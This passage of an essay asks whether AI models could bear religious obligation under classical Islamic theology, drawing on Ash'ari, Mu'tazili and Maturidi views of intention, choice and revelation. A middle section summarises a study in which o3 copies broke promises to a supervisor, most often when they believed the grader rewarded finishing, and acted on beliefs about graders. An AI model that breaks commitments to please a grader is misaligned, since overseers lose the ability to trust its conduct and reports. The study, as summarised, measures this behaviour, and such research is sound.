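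Adults of sound mind can also lose the ability to understand a command or intend to obey it for a few hours. Al-Baqillani exempted the heedless and the drunk because, while they are unaware of what they are doing, they cannot know their acts or specifically intend them, "let alone intend them for the sake of drawing near to God". Another Ash'ari argument is that obligating the heedless would lead to a contradiction. If God could obligate a man while he was heedless, God could also make heedlessness a condition of the command, which would then require the man to intend something he was unaware of.

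The exemption lasts only as long as the condition that causes it. *The Fundamentals of the People of the Sunnah and the Community*, a work of Sunni doctrine, cites the Prophet's instruction that anyone who sleeps through a prayer or forgets it should pray on remembering it, and his saying that only someone who is awake can be negligent. The sleeper has not sinned, but he must still perform the prayer when he wakes.

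Like the sleeper, a language model that is not processing a request cannot be addressed. But the sleeper wakes as the same person who missed the prayer, and he can remember that he missed it. A model keeps nothing from one conversation to the next unless its developers add memory.

The drunk was a harder case for jurists, because the Qur'an seems to address him directly when it tells believers not to approach prayer while drunk, until they know what they are saying (4:43). Those who thought a drunk man was under taklif cited this verse, along with the rulings that his divorces are valid and that he owes compensation for damage he causes. *Guidance of the Virtuous to Achieve the Truth* (1999), a modern edition of a work by the Yemeni jurist al-Shawkani (d. 1834), answers the point about divorce and damage as al-Juwayni did, but the verse still has to be explained.

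Al-Amidi gave two answers to the verse. It may address people who are still sober and tell them not to get drunk when they mean to pray, much as one might tell someone not to pray at night on a full stomach. Or it may address a man who is only tipsy and still has his reason, but is not composed enough to be sure of his words.

On either reading, the verse requires more than correct recitation. A man who has prayed all his life can probably recite the opening chapter of the Qur'an without a mistake while drunk, but under the verse he must still wait to pray until he knows what he is saying.

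According to al-Baqillani, the insane know and intend more of what they do than the drunk. An insane man might want bread, walk to the baker and buy some, and he would have intended to do so. But he does not intend to obey God, because he is not aware of acting under God's command. This makes him a closer comparison for an AI agent than the drunk is. An agent that books a flight goes through the steps in order and corrects its mistakes, so it may have something like an intention to book the flight, but nothing in the booking has to do with obeying God.

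### A model that says it will obey

Suppose someone asks a language model about the noon prayer. The model correctly describes the prayer's time, its number of cycles, the washing that comes first, and how it differs from the afternoon prayer. It explains that God commands the prayer, rewards those who perform it, and may punish those who neglect it without excuse. Then it writes that it accepts the command and intends to obey.

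No classical author considered such a case, but al-Ghazali's chain and al-Amidi's list can be applied to it one link at a time.

| Link | What the conversation shows | What rests on the model's word |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the act | The model can tell the noon prayer from other acts and answer new questions about it | Very little |
| Basic grasp of speech | It responds to what the question means | Very little |
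| The details on al-Amidi's list | It can state each of them and explain it | That it takes the command as addressed to itself |
| Intention to do the act | Nothing, since it performs no prayer | That it means to pray |
| Intention to obey | Nothing | That it would act because God commands it |

The top two rows rest on the assumption that using words correctly in new cases is enough for knowing what they mean. Someone who rejects that assumption, because of the objections raised in the discussion of reason, will move those rows into the last column as well.

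The third row is the hardest to judge. A professor of Islamic law who is not a Muslim can also recite al-Amidi's list, and when she says that God must be obeyed, she is reporting what Muslims believe. Her unbelief does not exempt her from taklif. Al-Amidi holds, with most Ash'aris and Mu'tazilis, that God can charge unbelievers even with duties such as prayer, and he argues this from the case of an unbeliever who is *able* to understand the address. So comprehension cannot require faith, but it does seem to require that a person be able to hear the words as a command to herself.

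The professor can plainly do that. We can't tell from the conversation whether the model can, because it might produce the same sentences if it were only describing other people's duties. Still, the model can clearly do more than al-Amidi's infant, who cannot state or use any of the details. Jurists who had only the transcript would need a ground other than al-Amidi's for placing the model with the infant and the insane.

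The statement "I intend to obey" is weaker evidence than the explanation before it. A wrong explanation would have shown that the model lacked knowledge, but the model could not make a mistake in announcing an intention. Under different instructions, the same model would announce the opposite just as fluently. A person can also lie about his intentions, but nobody doubts that he can form them.

### Muslim authors who deny that machines have intentions

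Several recent Muslim authors say that AI has no *niyya*. Their reasons differ, and some would apply to far more systems than others.

*Kalām, Humans and AI* (2026), a paper from the American University of Sharjah that draws mainly on the Mu'tazila, says that AI lacks reason, soul, spirit and intention. It describes AI systems as deterministic or probabilistic, very different from human will, and lacking both conscious intentionality and the inner dimension that gives human acts their meaning. But it qualifies this denial with the words "so far and to the extent that current developments seem to indicate".

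The point about probability concerns how today's models produce their output, so it can't exclude every possible AI, since a future system might work differently. It may not exclude present ones either. Knowing that a model picks its next word from a range of probabilities doesn't settle whether the system as a whole is aiming at something, just as a description of nerve cells doesn't settle whether a worshipper is. A theologian can reply that the worshipper also has a soul. That is a serious answer, but it makes the soul the reason for the difference, and the point about probability then adds little to the argument.

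Consciousness has more support in the classical texts, since al-Baqillani exempted the heedless because they were unaware of their acts. But the heedless man is conscious, and is thinking about his shop when he should be thinking about his prayer. The Ash'ari condition is awareness of the act, and the Ash'ari cases do not show whether something with no experiences could be aware in the relevant sense. If it could not, the condition excludes every unconscious machine, however capable, but not a conscious one, if such a machine is possible.

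The appeal to soul and spirit has the broadest implications, because if intention needs a spirit that only God can give, engineering can't supply it. But "so far" is an odd qualification for that lack, since progress in AI wouldn't affect it. It suits the claims about present technology much better. Even the appeal to spirit doesn't prove that a machine with intentions is impossible, because God could presumably give a spirit to whatever he chose. An Ash'ari, who holds that God creates everything that happens, would find that hard to deny.

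The Week's *Artificial intelligence and being* (2026) argues that AI is not an intellect because it lacks *niyya* (intention) and taklif. This can't help decide whether a machine could be a mukallaf, because it assumes that AI lacks taklif. The article also argues that AI can simulate sense but cannot embody wisdom, which requires a self with a place in a particular order. That may well be true of any machine, but taklif does not require such wisdom of ordinary people.

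Razzaq and Razzaq (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Moral Responsibility*, write that people cannot delegate moral agency, intention and accountability to machines without undermining responsibility and human dignity. This conclusion covers every possible AI. A believer cannot have a chatbot intend his noon prayer for him, however intelligent the chatbot becomes. But he cannot have his neighbour intend it for him either, even though the neighbour can intend his own. The rule against delegation therefore leaves open whether a machine could form an intention of its own.

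### What a trained system aims at

*Niyya* is hard to detect because the same act can serve different aims. *Kalām, Humans and AI* similarly says that an output may look identical on the surface and still lack moral weight. AI researchers face a practical version of this problem in reinforcement learning, the further training that strengthens whatever an automatic check, or grader, scores highly. The developers hope the model will learn to do what they want, but it might instead learn to do whatever the grader rewards. As long as the grader rewards the right things, nobody can tell the difference by watching.

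Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to separate the two aims. They used versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run meant to increase its abilities, with no safety training. They took two copies from the same stage and trained each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task, while company leaders prefer honesty. The other set swaps these preferences. Each copy then faced a coding task in which it could keep a promise to a supervisor or break it to get the work done.

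Late in the run, the copy that had learned that the grader rewards finishing broke its promise 87% of the time, compared with 9% for the copy that had learned that the grader rewards honesty. At an earlier stage, the figures were 40% and 24%. So by the later stage, whether the model kept its promise depended largely on what it believed the grader rewarded, even when it believed that the company's leaders wanted the opposite.

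Højmark and colleagues did not simply ask the models about their aims or put the grader's preferences in the instructions, because a model may act on a belief without mentioning it and may recognise a test. In one of their transcripts, a model concludes that it should side with the users because graders will reward that, though someone who saw only the choice would have called it loyalty to the users.

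Applying their paper to *niyya* is a new step, since it is not about religion and none of the Muslim authors above uses it. Suppose the model that promised to obey God is also scrupulously honest, and says each time that it tells the truth because God forbids lying. The chain can be applied to this honesty because, according to al-Amidi, most kalam theologians count refraining from an act as an act that God can command. The model could be honest for God's sake, but it could equally be honest for the developers' sake or a grader's.

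One could then train a copy of this model on documents describing graders that reward convenient lies. If the copy began to lie, that would be strong evidence that the original had been honest to earn the grader's reward, even if it had said it was obeying God. If the copy stayed honest, that claim would be more credible, though honesty might be a fixed habit. To rule that out, one would also have to change what the model believes God commands and see whether its conduct changed to match.

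The o3 results cast doubt on what models say about themselves, but they also count against the idea that a trained system has no aims. The late copies adjusted their behavior to what they believed a particular judge would reward, which is similar to what an observer would look for as a sign of obedience. Their interest in reward does not disqualify them, since al-Amidi expects the mukallaf to know that God's command carries reward. They fall short of al-Baqillani's standard because they were trying to draw near to a grader rather than to God.

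Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as a matter of degree that can vary with the setting, so their results do not show what every model aims at. They measured how much a model's beliefs about a grader change its behaviour, a change that can occur without the model being aware of its aim. Someone who thinks intention must be conscious can therefore accept all their figures and still deny that o3 intended anything.

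Failing to obey is different from being unable to obey. A man who prays only to impress his employer has not prayed for God's sake, but he is still under taklif because he could have. On al-Ghazali's chain, a model that served its grader would be exempt only if it *could not* have intended to obey God. If it did not understand who was commanding it, al-Amidi's list would exempt it. If it did understand, we would need to know whether a model whose aim comes from training can adopt a different one. In the promise test, the gap between the two copies grew from 16 percentage points to 78 as training went on, so the training clearly helped to set the aim, but this does not show whether the model had any choice about it.

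## Free choice and programmed choice

A model does not choose its training, and many people conclude that nothing it does afterwards can be a choice. Muslim theologians long argued over a similar worry about people. Most believed that God creates everything, including human acts, but they disagreed about whether such an act could still involve *ikhtiyar*, free choice between doing it and not doing it.

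Jahm ibn Safwan (d. 745) thought that people have no free choice. Al-Jubouri's *Human Acts in Islamic Philosophy* quotes him as comparing man to "a feather in the wind", without will, ability or choice. He thought we ascribe acts to people only as a figure of speech, as when we say that a tree bears fruit. If he was right, people have no more choice than machines, and it is hard to see why either should answer for anything. The Mu'tazila, the Ash'aris and the Maturidis all rejected his view but disagreed about what should replace it.

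### Three accounts of a human act

Suppose a man hears the call to prayer and stays in his chair. The Mu'tazila held that he produces his own sitting through a power (*qudra*) that he had before he sat and could have used to stand up instead. Thiele (2016), in *Conceptions of Self-Determination in Fourth/Tenth-Century Muslim Theology*, describes this as a power over alternatives, which covers an act and its opposite and makes neither necessary. The Mu'tazila denied that God creates the sitting, because they thought a just God could not punish a man for something God had made.

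The power to do either act does not explain why the man sat. The Mu'tazila of Basra, the leading branch in the tenth century, thought the act needed no further explanation. They agreed that motives make some acts more likely than others, and they used the word *ilja'* for a motive so strong that the agent can hardly resist it. But they argued that if the power could not work without a motive, the agent would no longer be autonomous. They accepted the odd consequence that a man who rolls over in his sleep determines his own movement without any motive.

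Abu al-Husayn al-Basri (d. 1044), a later Mu'tazili, disagreed. He reasoned that since power makes both acts equally possible but only one happens, something else must decide between them, and he identified it as the agent's strongest motive. He compared a motive to a needle. A man without a needle cannot sew, but he still has the ability. Unwillingness therefore differs from inability, because an unwilling man will act once his motives change.

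On the Ash'ari account, when a man sits, God creates the act. Al-Ash'ari argued that because God's power has no limits, nothing can come into existence through anyone else's power. The man has a power to sit, but God creates it in him at the moment he sits. It lasts only for that moment and extends only to sitting, so he could not have stood up instead. "If the unbeliever were capable of believing," al-Ash'ari wrote, "he would believe."

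Al-Ash'ari differs from Jahm because he keeps the distinction everyone recognises between trembling and walking. A man with a fever trembles whether he wants to or not, but he walks because he wants to. Under the doctrine of kasb, God creates both movements, but the man *acquires* only the walking, so he is accountable only for that. Thiele illustrates this with an example from the English philosopher John Locke, in which a man happily stays in a room without knowing that the door is locked. He stays of his own will, even though he could not have left.

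Al-Baqillani connected kasb with choice and intention instead of will. He held that willing is itself an acquired act, so if every acquired act had to be willed first, each act of will would need another before it, without end. In one of his explanations of what human power contributes, it gives the act an attribute, and God's command, praise and punishment apply to that attribute. Human power does not bring the act itself into existence.

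Scholars dispute whether al-Ash'ari himself gave the power any effect. Richard Frank, a modern historian of kalam, read him as granting people a causal power that God creates in them. Taskin objects that the only evidence for this reading in al-Ash'ari's text may be a single verb, in the statement that acquired acts "occur by" a created power.

Like the Ash'aris, al-Maturidi says that God creates the act and the human acquires it. But Özaykal (2024), in *The Celebrated Transcendence*, shows that al-Maturidi meant something different by "acquires", since he held that the man in the chair really could have stood up. Al-Maturidi divides an act into aspects that belong to different agents. When someone talks, God creates the words, but the person, not God, is the speaker.

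Al-Maturidi argued that God, not people, creates human acts, because a creator must know every detail of what he makes, and no person knows everything that happens when he takes a step. He also argued that people do choose their acts, because they are aware of choosing, and he considered this awareness as trustworthy as the senses. He added that natural causes work in only one direction, whereas a chosen act could have gone another way.

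Al-Maturidi agreed with the Ash'aris that the power exists only during the act. Özaykal thinks this leaves a gap in the theory. A decision is also an event, so God must create it, which makes it unclear what remains for the man to decide. Later Maturidis answered that people have a "particular" or "partial" will. *The Question of Whether Partial Will Is Subject to God’s Creation* connects this with their claim that human action includes a part that God does not create.

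| Question | Mu'tazili | Ash'ari | Maturidi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who brings the act into existence? | The human | God | God |
| When does the human have the power to act? | Before the act | Only during it | Only during it |
| Could the human have done otherwise? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Why is the human accountable? | He produced the act freely | He acquired it | He chose it |

### Duties beyond a creature's power

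The Ash'ari account has the awkward consequence that God commands people to do things they cannot do. When God commanded the man in the chair to pray, the man had the power to sit but not the power to pray. The same is true of every duty that anyone has ever neglected. Theologians called this *taklif ma la yutaq*, imposing what is beyond a creature's power. WikiShia's *Unbearable Obligation* presents this as a dispute about what is rationally possible, with the Ash'aris on one side and the Mu'tazila and the Twelvers on the other.

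The Twelvers could quote the Qur'an, which says that God does not charge a soul beyond its capacity (2:286). *Belief Concerning Taklif (Responsibility)*, a chapter of an early Twelver creed, explains that the Arabic word for capacity in this verse means less than a person's full strength, so God asks for less than people could manage. For example, he requires five prayers a day and thirty days of fasting a year, though most people could do more. Al-Maturidi argued that if God could command acts that do not really belong to the person, he could just as well command someone to do something yesterday.

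An Ash'ari can accept the verse as a report of what God has chosen to do, since the dispute is over what God could do. Ash'aris also distinguished kinds of impossibility; al-Amidi separated what is impossible in itself, such as moving and resting at the same time, from what is impossible because of something else, such as belief by a man who God knows will never believe. The man in the chair has working legs, and nobody is holding him down. In the everyday sense he can pray, even if he lacks what al-Ash'ari calls the power to do so. *Ash'ari's Theological Determinism and the Senses of 'Can'* argues that al-Ash'ari failed to distinguish two senses of "can", and concludes that he and the Mu'tazili 'Abd al-Jabbar may have been less opposed than they seem.

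This disagreement affects the common defence that a machine could not have done otherwise. If training has left a model unable to give an honest answer about some subject, then by Mu'tazili and Twelver principles it could have no duty to be honest about that subject. Al-Ash'ari could not excuse the model on that ground alone, because he thought no sinner could have done otherwise. He would have to ask whether the dishonest answer was more like a voluntary movement, such as walking, or an involuntary one, such as trembling.

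### Acting under threat

A person under coercion (*ikrah*) also does what somebody else has decided. Al-Baqillani held that such a person remains accountable. His examples, in Alaghbri's translation, are a man forced to divorce his wife, sell his property or pronounce words of unbelief. The man acquires the act, knows what he is doing and specifically intends it. Al-Baqillani requires nothing more of people who act without threats, so he sees no reason to treat the coerced man differently.

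Al-Baqillani answers the objection that the coerced man had no alternative by arguing that nobody can abandon an act at the moment of performing it, so in this respect the man is like everyone else. This does not mean that God will punish him. The Qur'an excuses a believer who denies his faith under compulsion while his heart remains firm (16:106), but the rule that excuses him is still addressed to him.

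Al-Baqillani also thought that coercion could affect only outward acts. A tyrant can force a man to say he disbelieves, but cannot force him to disbelieve, or to love, hate or will anything.

The Mu'tazila denied that God could command a forced act of worship. They argued that obedience has to deserve reward, and that a man with a sword at his neck would pray whether or not God had commanded it. Al-Juwayni noted that they did not apply this argument to prohibitions. If a tyrant threatens a man to make him kill someone, in their view God can still forbid the killing, and the threat only makes the man's test harder.

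Hanafi jurists held that coercion spoils a person's consent without removing his legal capacity. A man who signs a contract to save his life still chooses the lesser of two evils. The jurists decided the legal effect of coercion separately for each kind of act. Informed Comment's *Compulsion*, an old reference entry that cites the Hanafi manual *al-Hidaya*, says that the law protects people only from someone able to carry out his threat, whether a king or a thief. A person under such a threat may later dissolve a contract he was forced to make, and he may eat forbidden food to save life or limb. But the Hanafis treated a forced divorce as valid, because divorce depends on the husband deliberately speaking the words, even if he is unhappy with the result.

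A Mu'tazili would ask whether a prayer performed under threat could still be obedience, while a Hanafi would ask which rule applies to it.

Training weakens the responses that developers do not want, but it differs from coercion, which works on someone who already wants something else. The man with the sword at his neck would go back to his chair if the swordsman left. A trained model has no earlier wishes that it returns to when its developers stop watching, unless the training has failed. Training also shapes what the model is disposed to prefer, which al-Baqillani thought a tyrant could not do. In that respect it is more like an upbringing, or like being created with a certain character.

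### Can an algorithm question its goal?

Some Turkish authors have argued that a computer program cannot have free will. Çetingül (2023) presents this as true by definition in *Yapay Zekâda Bilinç ve Ceza Hukuku Açısından Faillik Tartışmaları*, an article on AI consciousness and agency in criminal law. Çetingül, a lawyer who was then studying for a master's degree in kalam, takes her argument from a 2022 paper by Génova, Moreno and Parra.

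One argument against AI having free will rests on the claim that an algorithm is defined by a goal that someone has coded into it from outside. On this view, a machine may fail to reach its goal, but it cannot question or change that goal without ceasing to be an algorithm. Since free will includes the ability to question one's goals, no algorithm could have free will, however good the technology becomes.

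The argument fits a chess program whose programmer set checkmate as its goal. It is harder to apply to a language model because the model's goal is unclear.

One candidate for a programmed goal is the goal of the model's training, which developers write down and the model cannot change. But that goal applies only during training. When someone later asks the finished model for a recipe, the program does not score the answer or adjust the model's parameters. Another candidate is the task a user gives the model. Models can question that task, and they sometimes refuse it or suggest a better one.

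This leaves the dispositions that training has produced, such as a tendency to be honest or to please a grader. Nobody coded these into the program. In the o3 experiments by Højmark and colleagues, the way the model weighed its grader's preferences changed between stages of training. Developers can run an honest model and a dishonest one with the same kind of program, but the numbers set by training differ. A tendency to please graders is therefore not part of the algorithm in the way that checkmate is part of the chess program's algorithm.

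Çetingül could reply that an AI still runs on a fixed procedure that can only multiply numbers. But a person's nerve cells follow fixed laws too, and if the soul is what makes people different, the definition of an algorithm no longer settles whether an AI can choose freely.

She might argue more plausibly that a model judges every goal by standards that came from its training, and cannot step outside all of them at once. This may well be true, but it is not clear that people can do it either. Abu al-Husayn's agent acts on his strongest motive, and he did not choose to feel hunger or fear pain. The three schools also set conditions on a person's relation to the act, and none requires him to choose his ultimate aims. The Mu'tazila require that he have power over the act and its opposite, the Ash'aris that he acquire it, and the Maturidis that he choose it.

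A fixed goal would still matter if it determined every act in advance. If God forbade a profitable act, a machine that could do nothing except increase a company's profits could not refrain from it for that reason.

Çetingül also quotes a 1959 lecture in which the Turkish mathematician Cahit Arf made a different argument. Arf said that the human brain feels free to do a given task or not, and that this quality involves an indeterminacy that machines lack. He thought a machine might come to resemble a brain if engineers could make undetermined subatomic processes affect its workings, but he believed they never would.

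Language models are already somewhat unpredictable because developers usually have them select each word partly at random, so the same question can receive different answers. But randomness is not ikhtiyar (free choice). When a man tosses a coin to decide whether to pray, the only choice made is his decision to toss it.

Bulgen (2025), in *Yapay Zeka’nın Neresindeyiz?*, agrees that present AI seems to lack will and consciousness, and describes it as a machine for recognising and predicting statistical patterns. But Bulgen, a professor of kalam, warns his colleagues against concluding too easily that AI could never be conscious. They often do so by defining the spirit as wholly immaterial. He objects that classical kalam mostly explained the world in terms of atoms and usually discussed spirit, consciousness and will in material terms.

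If he is right, theologians who say that matter cannot will anything have less support from the tradition than they may think. That doesn't mean engineers could produce a will, because Ash'aris hold that the human body is also made of atoms and that God creates any will in it.

### If God's creation does not excuse people

Al-Ash'ari believed that God creates every human act and that people still answer for the acts they acquire. No developer controls a model that completely. If God's creating an act does not excuse the man who performs it, then a developer's influence does not seem to excuse a machine either. This comparison does not appear in the works discussed here, but anyone who accepts al-Ash'ari's premises and rejects the conclusion has to explain what is wrong with it.

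The comparison shows only that being determined by someone else is not *by itself* an excuse. God also creates the fall of a stone, yet the stone is not accountable for falling. To be accountable, a machine would still need whatever lets a man acquire his act of walking.

The comparison also does not work for every school. A Mu'tazili rejects its premise, because he thinks a man *would* have an excuse if God had created his act. He can use the comparison in reverse and say that a machine is not accountable for acts its developer produces. He would then have to show that training produces the acts, rather than giving the machine motives as a teacher gives them to a student. A Maturidi accepts that God creates the act but says that the man chooses it, so he would ask whether the machine chooses anything.

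Some people will object that a human designer is not God, meaning that God may do as he likes with his creatures while a company has no such right. That would matter if the company claimed to judge the machine on the Last Day, but in the comparison God is still the judge, and the company has only helped to make the machine what it is.

A better reason is that God and a human being have different roles in the same act. In al-Maturidi's example, God creates the words, but the human being is still the one who speaks them. A developer and a machine are both created things, and the more one decides for the other, the less the other has left to decide. If a company trains a model to recommend the company's cars whenever anyone asks, the recommendation looks like the company's choice, which the model only delivers.

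But most of a model's output is not like that, and developers often cannot predict it. Al-Maturidi argued that people do not create their acts because they do not know them in every detail. By that standard, developers do not create their models' answers either. He also noted that when two people carry a load, each performs a separate act although they move the same object. Similarly, training a model and answering a question are separate acts, even if both help produce the answer. Parents also shape their children, and nobody thinks a strict upbringing cancels the duty to pray.

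A strict Ash'ari has even more reason to reject the reply. If God creates everything directly, the developer does not really cause the machine's answers. On this view, God creates the training and later the answers, in a regular order, just as he creates fire and then heat. The developer therefore would not create the machine's acts any more than parents create their son's.

Another reply appeals to our awareness of choosing. Al-Maturidi said that all people perceive themselves to be choosing, and that anyone who dismissed this as an illusion would have to doubt his eyes as well. Sunni teachers still use the argument. Rabbani, in *What Is the Maturidi Position on Actions of Servants (Af’al al-’Ibad)?*, says that we perceive our own choice, that the Qur'an affirms it and that we can understand it through reason. A man who believes that God created his act can still be sure that he chose it,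 because he experienced the choice, but nobody has this kind of evidence about a machine.

A model's report that it felt free to refuse proves little, as does its promise to obey God. One might instead look for evidence in its conduct that it can tell what it does from what happens to it, as a person can tell walking from trembling. Developers can insert words that a model did not produce into its answer. If the model could reliably tell which words were its own, it would have something resembling al-Ash'ari's distinction, though it might notice the difference without feeling anything.

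Still, al-Maturidi treats awareness as *evidence* for choice, and choice could exist without that evidence. The Mu'tazila of Basra held that a sleeper determines his movements without being aware of them, so they could not argue that a machine has no power over its acts merely because it does not feel that power. This reply therefore gives a Maturidi good reason to accept human choice and suspend judgement about machines, but it does not show that machines have no choice.

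### A model declines to help with fraud

Suppose a man asks a language model to write a letter tricking an elderly widow into revealing her bank password. The model declines and replies that the letter would be used to rob her. None of the three schools ruled on such a case, but each gives us something to look for.

In many products a separate program also checks requests and blocks any that match a list of forbidden subjects. If this filter had stopped the man's message before it reached the model, the model would not have declined anything, and on all three accounts it would have had no part in the result.

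When the model itself declines, a Mu'tazili must ask whether it had the power to write the letter. In one sense it plainly did, since it has the skill to write a con artist's letter for a novel. It also seems to pass Abu al-Husayn's test, by which an unwilling agent acts once his motives change. The model might well write a sample letter if it were told that a bank wanted one to warn its customers.

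The Basran Mu'tazila would be harder to satisfy, because they held that nothing makes a free agent's act necessary. If developers switch off the random numbers and give the model the same conversation, it will normally decline again in the same words. With the random numbers on, it might occasionally write the letter, but then a random number has made the difference. A Basran could also end the inquiry by saying that the power to act resides in a human body.

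Training creates a further difficulty for the Mu'tazila. If it has made refusing almost irresistible, the model is like the man who prays with a sword at his neck. More effective training therefore weakens the case for calling the refusal obedience. But the Mu'tazila accepted that God could forbid an act that someone was under pressure to commit. If criminals had trained a model to help with fraud, and it could still refuse, God could forbid it to help.

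An Ash'ari does not need to show that the model could have written the letter. Suppose that a filter would have deleted any fraudulent letter before it reached the user, and that the model did not know this. The widow would have been safe whatever the model did. But the model refused without the filter acting, like Locke's man, who stays in a locked room because he wants to. If the model knew what it was refusing and intended to refuse, its refusal looks more like a voluntary act, such as walking, than an involuntary one, such as trembling.

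But an Ash'ari also believes that God creates a power in the man who walks at the moment he walks. People know from their own experience that walking differs from trembling, but the transcript can't show whether God creates such a power in the model. If the power has no effect, as Taskin reads al-Ash'ari, a model with the power would decline in the same words as a model without it. Al-Baqillani thought the power does have an effect, which is to give the act the attribute that deserves praise or blame, but no measurement would reveal that attribute either. An Ash'ari could therefore admit that the model's reply looks chosen in every observable way and still class it with the falling stone.

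A Maturidi will ask whether the model was a natural cause, which can act in only one way, or an agent that could have acted either way. Al-Maturidi's condition is that the model could have answered the same man differently. Helping the bank and refusing the thief shows only that it responds to differences between cases. A thermostat does this too, though with far less subtlety, when it turns the heating on in cold weather and off in warm weather, and nobody credits it with choice.

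He also counted effort and struggle as part of the human contribution to an act. People are often drawn towards what they know by reason to be wrong, and they have to resist it. The model may have had competing tendencies, since its training rewards it for being helpful as well as for avoiding harm. One tendency prevailed, but that doesn't show that the model struggled, since a stronger current of water also prevails over a weaker one without struggling. A Maturidi who accepts the particular will would also have to believe that some part of the refusal was the model's own and not created by God. Al-Maturidi could point to each person's experience of choosing, but a later Maturidi would need other evidence that a machine chooses.

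## Receipt of revelation and whom it addresses

A machine that reasoned and chose freely might still not know what God wanted of it. In the Qur'an (17:15), God says that he never punishes until he has sent a messenger. The schools disagree about whether anyone has duties before the messenger comes.

### Duties before revelation

The Ash'aris held that nobody has a duty to know God before revelation reaches them. They granted that someone who grew up alone on an island could work out that the world has a maker. But al-Ash'ari distinguished learning something through reason from having a duty to learn it, as Ardoğan (2005) explains in *Kelam Ekollerine Göre İlahi Mesajın Ulaşmadığı Kimsenin Allah'ı Bilme Yükümlülüğü*. On this view, an islander who never thinks about the question has not sinned. Ash'aris also cited Qur'an 4:165, where God says that he sent messengers so that people would have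 no argument against him. They argued that if reason alone could bind people, God would have mentioned reason there instead.

Their opponents replied that reason already gives people a proof in outline and the prophets fill in the details. Some commentators took "messenger" in Qur'an 17:15 to include reason.

'Abd al-Jabbar (d. 1025) explained how, on the Mu'tazili view, reason obliges people to know God. A man notices that the people around him disagree about religion, accuse one another of error and talk about punishment after death. He starts to fear that his inattention may harm him. Reason requires anyone who can avert a likely harm to avert it, so his first duty is to reflect, and he has this duty before he accepts any scripture.

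The Mu'tazila added that if every duty came from revelation, a listener could leave any prophet without an answer. Suppose a prophet invites a man to examine his miracle. The man replies that he will look only if he has to, that only a scripture could oblige him, and that he can't know the scripture is genuine until he has looked. An Ash'ari could respond that a duty may bind a man who has not yet verified it.

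However, reason cannot discover every duty. According to Moral Apologetics' *John Hare's God's Command*, 'Abd al-Jabbar held that any sane adult knows that wrongdoing, ingratitude to a benefactor and a lie that does no good are evil, but that people can learn of the duties to pray and fast only from reliable reports.

The Maturidis were divided, and both sides claimed the support of Abu Hanifa (d. 767). He reportedly said that nobody who sees the heavens, the earth and himself has an excuse for not knowing the Creator, and that reason would have made this knowledge a duty even if God had sent no messenger. He excused people only from the detailed rules of the law, until proof of those rules arrived. The Maturidis of Samarkand took his statement literally, though they added that God imposes the duty and reason is only the means of learning it. Those of Bukhara agreed with the Ash'aris and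 claimed that Abu Hanifa meant people living after a messenger had come, which Ardoğan thinks contradicts his words.

The Samarkand scholars held that an adult who dies before having enough time to work out that God exists, and who has adopted neither belief nor unbelief, escapes punishment. They held that an adult who has had enough time and still has no belief goes to hell. They refused to set this time at three days, the period an apostate gets to reconsider, because some people need longer than others and only God knows how long each person needs.

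Twelver theologians agree with the Mu'tazila that reason can recognise right and wrong without revelation. But Bhojani (2013), in *Moral Rationalism and Independent rationality as a source of Sharīʿa*, finds that Twelver jurists today make little or no use of such judgements when they derive rules. According to WikiShia's *Ayah 15 of Surah al-Isra*, Twelvers read the verse as requiring messengers to complete God's argument before he punishes anyone.

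None of these authors discussed machines. If a machine could reason but no revelation addressed it, their principles would seem to give these results:

| School | Duties before revelation | Duties of the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Mu'tazila | To know God and keep the moral duties that reason recognises | The same, but not prayer or fasting |
| Maturidis of Samarkand | To know God, after time to reflect | To know God |
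| Ash'aris and Maturidis of Bukhara | None | None |
| Twelver Shi'a | Reason recognises right and wrong, but punishment awaits a messenger | Perhaps moral duties, without punishment |

The Mu'tazili result is less secure than it looks, because 'Abd al-Jabbar's argument starts from a person's fear of harm to himself. A language model can explain why hell is frightening, but if nothing can go badly for the model itself, it has no harm to avoid and the argument doesn't apply to it.

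Thumama ibn Ashras (d. 828), another Mu'tazili, would have excluded many more creatures from taklif. He held that God commands belief only from those in whom God has made knowledge of himself unavoidable. The rest, like other creatures outside taklif, exist to serve and to be a lesson to others. He applied this view to children who die without knowing God, but it would also apply to a machine without that knowledge.

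A machine's lack of puberty might matter less to some Mu'tazilis than to the later jurists. Abu al-Hudhayl (d. 841) held that a child must know God's unity and justice on reaching the age of discernment.

### People whom no message reached

Theologians used the word *fatra* for a gap between prophets in which people had lost or corrupted the earlier message. Many also applied it to anyone living out of reach of a prophet's call. Rabbani, in *Is Imam al-Ghazali's View on the Excused Ignorant Valid?*, quotes al-Jurjani, a later theologian, as saying that a person whom no prophet's call has reached is not accountable.

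Al-Ghazali asked what it takes for a call to reach someone. In a passage of his *Faysal al-Tafriqa*, available in English as *The Salvation of Non-Muslims*, he divided the Byzantine Christians and Turks of his time into three classes:

- Some had never heard Muhammad's name, and al-Ghazali excused them.
- Some lived beside Muslims or among them and had heard of the Prophet's character and miracles. Al-Ghazali considered them unbelievers.
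- Some had heard since childhood only that a liar named Muhammad had claimed to be a prophet. Al-Ghazali excused them too, because a report like that gives nobody a reason to look further.

Al-Ghazali holds that anyone who hears an accurate report of the revelation has a duty to investigate it. If they feel no urge to find out whether it is true, he blames love of worldly life and calls their indifference unbelief. He also considers it unbelief to abandon the search. But he says God will pardon a person who searches sincerely and dies before finding the truth.

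Muslim writers still use this classification. Rabbani cites the contemporary scholar Nuh Keller, who excuses anyone whose only knowledge of Islam comes from newspaper stories about ayatollahs and bombers. *The Fate of Non-Muslims* (Brown, 2018) similarly holds people responsible only if someone has reliably presented Islam to them. Rabbani also quotes a hadith in which the Prophet says that any Jew or Christian who hears of him and dies without believing will go to hell. If al-Ghazali is right, "hears of him" must mean hearing a reasonably accurate account.

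### A model trained on the Qur'an

Developers train large language models on text that includes the Qur'an in many translations, along with commentaries, sermons and a great deal of writing hostile to Islam. A model can often recite a verse and explain what scholars have said about it. Whether it has received the message in the sense that matters for taklif is a new question. Answering it requires distinguishing between possessing a text, hearing it and being someone it addresses.

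Possessing the Qur'an does not by itself give someone duties. If a copy washed up on a remote island and the islander who found it couldn't read Arabic, al-Ghazali would presumably still excuse him. An AI model differs from the islander because it can use the text it has stored. But nobody thinks a hard disk has duties, even though a disk with a perfect copy of the Qur'an has a better claim to possess the text than a model that sometimes misquotes it.

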